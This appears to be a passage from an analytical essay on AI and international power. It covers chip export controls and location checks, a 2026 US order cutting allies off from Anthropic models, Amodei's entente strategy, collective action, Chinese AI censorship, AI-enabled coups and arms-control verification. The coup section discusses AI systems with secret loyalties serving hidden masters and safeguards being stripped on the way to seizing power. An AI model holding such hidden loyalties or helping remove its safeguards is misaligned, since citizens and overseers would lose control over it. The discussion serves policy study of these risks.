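Smugglers have found ways around the controls. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth 2.5 billion dollars to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. In June, the Commerce Department said it had closed a possible loophole for shipments through third countries.

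The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exported chips easier to trace. Under the draft, the government could rely on site inspections, statements by companies or location signals. To check a chip's location by signal, a trusted server sends a message that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip over fibre of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone trying to cheat can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a fast reply can confirm that a chip is within range, but a slow one does not prove that anyone moved it.

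The chip industry's trade association said the bill's chip-tracking requirements might be infeasible. But a member of Congress who co-sponsors the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three chip-security proposals that senators might add to the annual defence bill.

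*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Inspections need only be "periodic" rather than random, which could give a company time to move incriminating items before inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department could also wait up to a year after the bill became law before requiring any checks. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports both criticisms.

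The text also describes one-way monitoring, which covers chips sent to or moved within a foreign country but gives foreign governments no matching view of chips in American data centres. This makes sense if the only aim is to stop smuggling, but the United States also learns where its allies' computing power is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours an American-led partnership to develop AI, notes that keeping the controls lets the participating states use their hold on chip supply "to achieve other objectives". Demands grew in the same way in the sonar pact.

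### Eighteen days without a model

In June 2026, the United States showed that it could cut allies off from AI models as well as chips. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The order applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

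The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The controls were a response to a way around Fable's safeguards, so the government may have had a good reason to impose them. But it did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

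The interruption was short, which matters if harm is all that counts. On Pettit's account, though, the allies' position is much the same now that the models are back, because the United States could repeat the order and the allies have no say in whether it does.

Allies have an alternative to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A country could run such a model on its own computers and keep using it whatever Washington decided. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this choice also carries political risk, and few allies would be comfortable relying on Chinese models for their cyber defence.

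The newest American-led partnership looks more like CoCom than like Athens. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration under an initiative called Pax Silica, agreeing to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It will probably matter less than who runs the cargo checks proposed for Panama. Those checks are a 50-million-dollar project, proposed alongside a 250-million-dollar fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found it unclear who would pay for these commitments and monitor them.

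### The case for a coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would try to lead in AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries (the carrot) in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

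He argues more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI could let an autocracy watch and suppress its people without needing their cooperation, and that only a country with comparable AI could defend itself against AI-run drones and cyberattacks. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, a small lead could become impossible to overcome. On these assumptions, if one country refuses to lead, another will, and it may be China under the Chinese Communist Party.

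Amodei also wants limits on the democracies. He would ban them from using AI for mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and have them use it for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He fears that a few people could control an army of drones, and he counts AI companies, including his own, among the dangers. These limits mainly protect citizens from their own governments. They leave open how a junior member of the coalition could overrule its leader or quit.

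### Objections to the coalition

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that even people who want America to win should reject the strategy, which he calls fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security. He says nobody knows how to control the systems that the coalition would race to build, so the winner might lose control to its own AI. Amodei devotes a large part of the 2026 essay to this danger but thinks companies can manage it. If companies cannot control their AI, how fairly the coalition treats its members will hardly matter.

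*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when the leading democracy has itself attacked other countries. It adds that Amodei's essay never mentions the United Nations. Amodei could reply that the UN has little power to restrain a state with far better AI. But as the objection shows, his plan assumes that the leading state will still be a well-behaved democracy when its advantage is greatest.

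The bargain offered to adversaries also combines an offer with a threat. In Amodei's words, they would "receive all the benefits and not fight a superior foe". Sharing medicines and technology is an offer, because it gives a country something it did not have. Refusing to sell the country chips is not coercive unless it had some claim to them. But the bargain is coercive if the coalition would use its military superiority against a peaceful state that refused, even if accepting would make that state richer.

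A coalition could also demand more as its lead grows. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) supports the plan and proposes first offering China the benefits of AI on condition that it stops aggression against its neighbours. Corr argues that these benefits would be so valuable that it "would not be much more of an ask" to require democratic reforms too. Many people would welcome both results, but a coalition able to demand one reform after another could also demand things that benefit only itself, and a country that refused would have no other source of those benefits.

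A country that expects this may act before the lead becomes decisive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that adversaries might even start a war to stop the United States from gaining AI that could threaten their survival, though they note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest also doubt that such an overwhelming advantage is possible, but fear of one could be enough to start a war.

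### What would show that a leader is holding back

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use such power to destroy them. Promises are weak evidence because a leading state may lose little by breaking them. If it could gain 100 by exploiting its advantage and would lose 30 in reputation, it would still break its word. It may also care less about its reputation once it no longer needs anyone else.

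Spending money to show good intentions does not solve the problem, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from being left alone until it is strong, so it will spend just as much. A deposit that the leader loses only if it breaks its promise works better in principle. In this example the deposit would have to be worth more than 70, and someone would have to hold it where the leader could not seize it. Patell and Guest think such deposits are among the more promising signals, though largely untried.

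The most convincing step a leading state can take is to give up the ability to do harm. For example, developers could build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Adversaries would then have to verify that the known systems really do refuse and that no secret ones exist, and they can't yet do either reliably. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very hard if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if they were unsure. One administration's restraint would also be weak evidence of future restraint, because a new government might abandon it.

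Allies can look for more ordinary evidence. The leader might accept inspections of its own chips, lose a vote on export rules and comply against its own interests, or let a member leave without punishing it. Lifting the June order is weaker evidence, since the department that imposed it also chose when to end it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access and run models on computers they control. If the United States let its allies hold working copies of its best models, it could no longer switch those copies off. But every copy would be another target for thieves, and anyone who obtained one could cheaply train away its safeguards. A leader could therefore have an honest reason to keep the ability to switch models off, which makes it hard for allies to tell caution from a wish to dominate.

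## Coordination among a few, denied to the many

Arden can lead a bloc partly because its allies struggle to combine against it. Similarly, small groups within a country often prevail over much larger ones because the larger groups struggle to organise. AI could help larger groups organise, but it could also help a government or company stop them from doing so.

### Five processors and half a million households

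Suppose Arden's five fish processors want a tariff on imported fish. It would earn each of them 1 million dollars a year and cost each of the country's 500,000 households 20 dollars. The households would lose 10 million in total, twice what the processors would gain. A campaign for or against the tariff costs 400,000 dollars. Any one processor would profit even if it paid for a winning campaign alone. The households could fund an opposing campaign for 80 cents each, but one household's contribution hardly affects the outcome, and a household that gives nothing gets the same cheap fish if the others win.

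The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave three reasons why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit. Any one member, or handful of members, is less likely to gain enough to justify providing the benefit for everyone. Organising more people also takes more money and effort, including communicating, bargaining and paying staff.

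AI tools mostly affect the cost of organising, and they reduce it far more for large groups than for small ones. If it takes 5 dollars to reach and consult each household, the households need 2.5 million dollars before they can start a campaign. An AI facilitator that charged 5 cents per household would reduce that to 25,000 dollars. The five processors would save almost nothing, since they can already meet over lunch. Even at the lower cost, though, each household would still have little reason to pay its 80 cents.

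History suggests that easier communication is not enough for large groups to organise. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) recalls Adam Smith's observation that merchants in towns combined easily while farmers, scattered across the countryside, could not. Better transport and communications have since made it easier for farmers in rich countries to organise. Consumers have better communications too, yet Olson knew of no major country where most of them belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers.

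One difference is that farm organisations found what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Several collect dues out of the rebates members receive from farm cooperatives. Farmers have also become a much smaller group in rich countries, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the incentives mattered. Olson adds that established and well-paid groups usually have better access to such incentives. Doctors, for example, organised before labourers, and the unemployed have no workplace to picket.

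AI might supply some of the missing incentives. A consumers' association could offer paying members an AI delegate that negotiates their bills, and spend part of the dues on fighting the tariff. Where people already want to help, tools that reduce the time it takes may also be enough. Someone who cares about a cause may gladly give it ten minutes but not an evening every week. Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for religious and charitable groups, whose members are not mainly seeking material gain.

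Small groups could always agree among themselves, but they usually needed many other people to carry out their plans. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A group with enough AI workers could attempt something as large without persuading a workforce that the project was acceptable. Such a group would care more about secrecy than about the price of its tools, and it could probably afford private ones.

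AI seems likely to help large groups organise and to make small groups less dependent on them. As AI takes over more work, the second effect could outweigh the first, because a strike has little force when nobody needs the strikers' labour.

### Withholding the means to organise

The processors could also win by keeping the households disorganised. Governments have much more power to do this than companies. *Development and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, 2005) tries to explain why some autocracies had grown rich without becoming freer. Growth usually helps an opposition by bringing people into cities, improving communications and educating potential leaders. A ruler who cut off everything opponents could use would also wreck the economy.

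Their answer is that rulers ration "coordination goods", which matter a great deal for organising an opposition but relatively little for economic growth. The goods they list are political rights such as free speech and assembly, wider human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, a free press, and accessible higher education. Rulers can safely be more generous with other public goods. Fidel Castro improved health care in Cuba and North Korea taught nearly everyone to read, but both governments tightly restricted coordination goods.

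Bueno de Mesquita and Downs examined about 150 countries from 1970 to 1999 and report that allowing a free press and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent. A 90% chance would fall to between 70% and 77%, depending on whether the figure means percentage points or a proportion of the original chance. Some of the effect may run the other way, since a government that is already losing power may be unable to silence its critics.

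Their account assumes that rulers can separate political coordination from economic coordination. This is hard with a general tool, because banning AI facilitators would deny them to firms settling contracts as well as to the opposition. But a language model can separate the two kinds of coordination much more finely by reading each request. It could help two companies plan a joint delivery and refuse to help their drivers plan a strike.

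### What Chinese censors removed

The best evidence that a government may fear organisation more than criticism comes from China in the early 2010s. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly which ones disappeared. They found 87 bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. They then compared the share of posts that censors removed during each burst with the share removed on the same topic at quieter times.

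During events that involved protest or had the potential to cause it, the share of posts that censors removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points from its usual level of around 3–5%. It fell by 1 point during discussions of government policy and by 4 during other news. Censors removed posts that supported the government along with posts that attacked it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodine in salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt in one province. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but censors removed much of the discussion. They also deleted posts on a local site praising an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people.

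Researchers could not learn by observation what happened to posts that websites held back before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted their own posts, assigning the types of post at random. They confirmed the pattern, finding that censors let through criticism of top leaders and even posts about protests that took place abroad or only online. One likely reason censors allow criticism is that the central government can learn from it which local officials are making people angry.

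King and colleagues concluded that Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains", a line quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013). "Individually free" is too generous, because their data could not capture self-censorship or the effect of arresting bloggers. Other scholars read the government's motives differently. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites Tai's finding that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

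Censoring social media in China took many people. Two-thirds of the sites in the experiment used automatic review, but this review relied mostly on keywords and worked badly. King and colleagues also built a social media site, and staff at the company that supplied its software advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this they estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting those who worked for the government.

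Language models can do much of what keyword filters could not. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analysed part of a leaked dataset containing a prompt for a model to sort online content for "public opinion monitoring", meaning the tracking and control of public sentiment. The paper suggests that companies are automating work that once took thousands of employees. The prompt gave top priority to subjects that sometimes lead to protests, such as pollution and labour disputes, but it also covered political satire. It is unclear who built the dataset, so it is weak evidence about official policy. Still, censors who no longer depend on scarce human reviewers can suppress criticism as well as organisation.

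ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) finds that the Chinese authorities use language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AI does the first scan but human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases, partly because internet users rely on slang and coded language that take deep cultural knowledge to understand. The Carnegie Endowment also describes leaked material on surveillance systems that China exports, which use AI to score behaviour and flag suspicious users for analysts to review.

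Chatbots can discourage organising without a censor reading the conversation. When Kris Li asked about labour protests in China, Alibaba's Qwen 3 model replied that disturbing the social order was prohibited. When asked in English, it could still name problems such as the lack of independent trade unions. This is a small test of one model, but such an assistant would probably discourage a worker who wanted help starting a union.

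### The people who carry out orders

Each of those tens of thousands of censors could also work slowly, overlook a post or talk to a journalist. Rulers depend on such people for almost everything, which limits what they can do. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

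Suppose an illegal order will succeed only if all five of a country's regional commanders obey, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all five obey 33% of the time. If fear of being monitored cuts each commander's chance of refusing to 5%, all five obey 77% of the time. If four are instead replaced with AI systems that always obey, and the fifth still has a 20% chance of refusing, the figure is 80%. Replacing all five raises it to 100%.

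In practice, whether officers refuse an order depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. Refusing is fairly safe if the others refuse too, but an officer who refuses alone risks prison for nothing. Monitoring therefore also works by making officers afraid to find out what their colleagues think. A ruler can in effect keep the government's own staff from coordinating by using AI that can read messages, even if it cannot replace soldiers.

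Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that replacing people with AI would remove one of the oldest checks on power. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, whose loyalty they have to earn and keep. AI systems could be loyal to one person from the start. They could also have secret loyalties, serving a company executive, for example, while appearing to serve the government that bought them. And a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outplan everyone else.

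Forethought said in April 2025 that these dangers depended on AI far more advanced than the systems of the time. Some of them require less advanced AI than others. A robot coup requires robots that can fight, but an elected leader who wants to weaken the courts and harass opponents mostly needs office work done. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce every minor rule against the opposition and none against friends. AI could also weaken citizens' hold on their government if the government came to depend on taxes from AI companies rather than from workers. Forethought compares this to oil-rich states, where governments that can live off oil revenue often become less accountable.

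Subordinates can also misuse their discretion. An official who can resist an illegal order can also take bribes or obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose. Someone who trusts the current government may therefore welcome AI that simply follows orders, but such a system would follow the next government's orders just as readily.

### Replacing the check that people provide

Forethought mainly proposes building some of this reluctance into the AI systems. Developers would train them to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and would have outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. No single person could command enough military AI to seize power. Armed forces would buy from several suppliers whose systems came from different AI developers, so that one compromised developer could not control all the systems. Developers would share their best planning and strategy tools with the public where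 this was safe, and otherwise with auditors, journalists and legislators from several parties.

The hardest part may be deciding what a system should do when the law is unclear, as it often is in a constitutional crisis. If the system follows what its rule-writers intended, they gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Officials and soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but such a committee would not face that limit. Forethought recommends testing the rules and the systems on a huge range of strange cases. This would help, but it would not settle who makes the final decision.

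A leader might also remove the safeguards on the way to taking power. Forethought replies that some of them are hard to remove alone, since a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service. But a government can press a company hard to rewrite them, as the June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off two models suggests. Forethought argues more persuasively that many people who would seize power if it were easy would not spend years planning it, so even removable safeguards could prevent a lot of attempts.

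Forethought also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary. A single project might be safer from theft and under less pressure to race, but no rival would have the skill to check its systems.

### Would a well-organised few keep to the law?

A group that coordinates better than everyone else may not want to overthrow the law. Even the strong usually lose less by trading and compromising than by fighting, so groups with very different amounts of power often live under the same rules. The ability to coordinate may also grow gradually, in which case the public would see the harm building up and could act before it became extreme.

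The first point is correct but incomplete, because the cost of fighting depends on how well others can resist. Suppose a small group earns 60 million dollars a year under the law and could take 100 million by seizing power. If resistance would cost the group 50 million, it does better by obeying the law. But if it has kept everyone else from organising, so that resistance would cost only 20 million, it does better by seizing power. On Pettit's account, the group would then dominate the others even if it never seized power.

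The group may not need to break the law. Arden's processors get their tariff through an ordinary vote. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, executives whose AI systems draft and evaluate most of a government's proposals could seize control of it but don't, because its decisions already favour them. Gradual change would not necessarily help the public, because people who notice a problem still have to organise against it. Change may not be gradual anyway if AI begins to speed up its own development, as Forethought expects.

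Cheap organising tools also help oppositions, which is a stronger reason for hope. According to Forethought, one of the main benefits of coordination tools is protecting large groups from exploitation by a few. 80,000 Hours says competition between AI companies could give nearly everyone access to capable models. People also organise under harsh conditions without such tools. King and colleagues cite an estimate by the sociologist Sun Liping that China had 180,000 "mass incidents", such as protests, in 2010.

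Protest may benefit from these tools more than Olson's argument implies, because larger protests are safer for each person who attends. If the police can arrest 500 people, each protester's chance of arrest is one in two in a crowd of 1,000 and one in 200 in a crowd of 100,000. Many people would join a large protest but not a small one. An AI mediator could collect secret promises to attend and announce the protest only once 100,000 people had signed up.

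The government would have AI too, and it could tolerate many more mistakes than a court could. Suppose 1,000 of a city's million residents are organising a protest, and a monitoring system flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. The list would contain 900 organisers and 9,990 other people. A government willing to block all 10,890 phones for a week would cut off most of the organisers.

The government could also flood the mediator with false promises, so that a few hundred people turned up expecting a crowd, or it could seize the list of names. A mediator that checked that each promise came from a different real person, and revealed only the total, would be harder to defeat. But people would still need some way to know that the government was not running it.

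## Verification and surveillance

Verification means checking, on agreed terms, whether a party keeps a specific commitment, as when an inspector counts missiles. Surveillance means collecting information about a party beyond what it has agreed to have checked, as when a government scans messages to find protesters. Both may use much the same software. One visit can also involve both, because an inspector who enters a building to look for one thing will see others.

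### Four tests

One can tell verification from surveillance by asking what the parties agreed to have checked, whether the inspected party consented, whether the inspector accepts the same checks, and what happens to the information afterwards.

The jointly controlled fishery auditor does well on all four criteria, since the three states agreed on the one question it answers, are all audited in the same way, and have the vessel tracks deleted. If Arden used those tracks to learn when Calder's coastguard stays in port, it would be spying on Calder, even though the data came from the same sensors.

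Verification becomes surveillance, by definition, when it goes beyond the agreed scope or when the data is reused for something nobody agreed to. Reciprocity is less essential, since a tax inspector does not have to show taxpayers her own accounts. It matters more between rivals, because a state that must open its own factories to inspectors has a reason to keep inspections narrow. According to the forum post *if you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory spent two decades X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American products in Utah.

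Consent is the hardest to judge. Allied inspectors monitored Germany's disarmament quite effectively in the 1920s, but Germany had accepted them because it had lost the First World War. A state that signs under threat agrees to the scope of the inspections without much choice.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Even an inspection that passes all four tests in theory can reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

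In the model, one state wants to stop another from arming. Suppose Arden wants to stop Borey from building missile boats. In each period, Arden either attacks, starts an arms race or offers Borey a settlement of their disputes. Borey decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to build boats in secret, at a cost of *k* and with a chance *s* of succeeding in that period. If it succeeds, it reveals the boats at once to use them as leverage. If it fails, Arden detects the attempt with probability *p*, which is higher if Borey has admitted inspectors.

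Let *V* be the surplus from the deal, and *G* what Borey would gain by becoming armed, compared with being punished for trying. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, a deal can keep Borey honest if

*V* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*) ≥ *sG* − *k*.

The left side is the most Arden can offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that cheating would end the payments. The right side is what Borey can expect to gain by cheating. If *V* is 50 million dollars, *s* is 10%, *G* is 200 million and *k* is 2 million, the right side is 18 million, so Arden has to notice at least 29% of failed attempts.

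Arden does not need inspectors if its satellites and spies can reach 29% by themselves. Otherwise Borey has to let inspectors in, and they will pick up collateral information, meaning anything they learn beyond whether Borey is keeping the agreement. They might see where Borey keeps its existing warships or how little ammunition it has. Such information makes an attack more attractive to Arden.

Arden will therefore keep the deal only if it is worth more than exploiting what the inspectors have learned. Borey will limit the concessions it offers, because it could instead expel the inspectors and arm openly. A deal is possible only if the value to Arden of exploiting the information and the value to Borey of arming openly add up to no more than the total value of peace.

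This limits how much inspections can reveal. If Arden would be tempted to attack only if inspections caught more than 40% of violations, any detection rate from 29% to 40% would work. If it would be tempted at 20%, no rate works, and the two states pay for an arms race that both would rather avoid.

Without the ceiling, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting cheating is, because inspections could be good enough to reveal any violation immediately. Arden could then respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. In this model, fear that the inspected state will cheat can prevent an agreement only if that state also fears what the inspector will do with the information.

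The severity of the problem depends partly on what else inspectors could see nearby. They can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases, where they could see much more.

### UNSCOM in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify much of this disarmament. Iraq hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. It kept obstructing inspectors even though, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, with plans to resume them once sanctions ended.

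Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the American campaign to overthrow Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but a search would reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes, was also responsible for his personal safety. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

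UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq could verify compliance for the UN and also serve as surveillance for the CIA. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. UNSCOM had a written mandate, but Iraq had accepted it after a military defeat, no one inspected the United States in return, and some of the information went to a government that wanted to remove Saddam Hussein.

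UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN inspectors did not return for almost four years. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but this did not reassure them because Iraq had hidden its programmes so well in the past.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence explains Iraq's resistance well, but it is much weaker on whether a clean inspection report would have satisfied an American government that wanted Saddam gone.

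### Agreements that needed less access

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

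In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile facilities anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own plants on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower checks. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, had the same first stage as the SS-25, which it allowed. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions, which did not reveal the permitted missile's design.

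The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength. This complicates the theory, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always object that it would help spies. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

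Agreements like the INF Treaty have become rare. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Why better sensors may not help

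Sensors improved greatly over the same period. Politics probably explains most of the decline in agreements, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) gives one reason why better technology does not necessarily lead to more agreements. Vaynman considers how a technology affects what states can observe without each other's help, whether it lets an inspector demonstrate control over the information collected, and whether it makes weapons easier to hide.

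A satellite that can watch Borey's shipyards may remove the need for inspectors. A neutron detector at a factory gate gives the inspected side some confidence about what the inspector is learning, but even with promises from its operator, a drone that films the whole site gives much less.

AI can extract more information from photographs and logs. Suppose inspectors currently catch 25% of violations by photographing Borey's shipyard, slightly too few for a deal. AI analysis of the same photographs might raise this to 50%, which would be enough. But if it could also identify which of Borey's warships were unfit for sea, Borey might stop allowing photographs. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* is sceptical of strong predictions in either direction, and argues that AI and remote sensing do not by themselves help or hinder the spread of nuclear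 weapons.

How much access inspectors need, and what that access exposes, also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell them from their civilian versions, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. If a military technology looks like its civilian version, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is used almost everywhere, that access exposes more unrelated secrets.

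| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from the civilian version | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on outside observation or limited inspections |
| Hard to tell from the civilian version | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The pattern is striking, but the scores involve a lot of judgement. They give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has no verification system, so something else must explain the difference. They also count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory,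 though few governments would want to restrict cars and lorries even if inspections were perfectly safe.

Missiles better show how a change in the technology can help. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more importance to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Later, the Soviet Union put missiles in silos and built larger rockets for space, which made the two easy to tell apart. AI developers could similarly run their largest training jobs in dedicated data centres, away from military work.

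### What data-centre logs reveal

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI training runs somewhere between missiles and biotechnology in ease of verification. They need thousands of advanced chips, a lot of power and large buildings, all of which are fairly visible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders can detect a facility with the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or more, though this rests on a single analysis. But the same building may also serve ordinary customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

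Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without stopping either. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a secretariat governed by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips.

Records detailed enough to confirm a declaration could also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. Regular reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might reveal how reliable its computers are. An analyst who combined these records and reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research might work out when the next model was due. Anyone who keeps the records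 can also analyze them again in ten years with better AI.

Suppose China fears these inferences and hands over less data. American officials then become less certain that China is complying, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. Those demands give China more to fear, so China restricts the data further. Better AI analysis can make this worse because it lets inspectors infer more from the same data.

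Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the science did not determine how many inspections were enough. Opponents of a ban stressed that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which was possible, although nobody knew how practical it was. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

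Daley's feedback loop is plausible, but he gives no case in which all of it has happened. The opposite happened in the INF talks when negotiators found a narrower check that was good enough. Daley also stresses that his agreement depends on both sides wanting warning. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to share its plans.

Researchers can partly measure whether a narrow check is good enough for AI. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much hidden computation an inspector could rule out by measuring the electricity that Nvidia A100 chips use. In the worst case, the inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared machine's capacity. A schedule designed to fool the inspector hid at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the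 inspector re-run the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%. However, re-running the declared work requires access to it, and a laboratory may want to keep that work secret.

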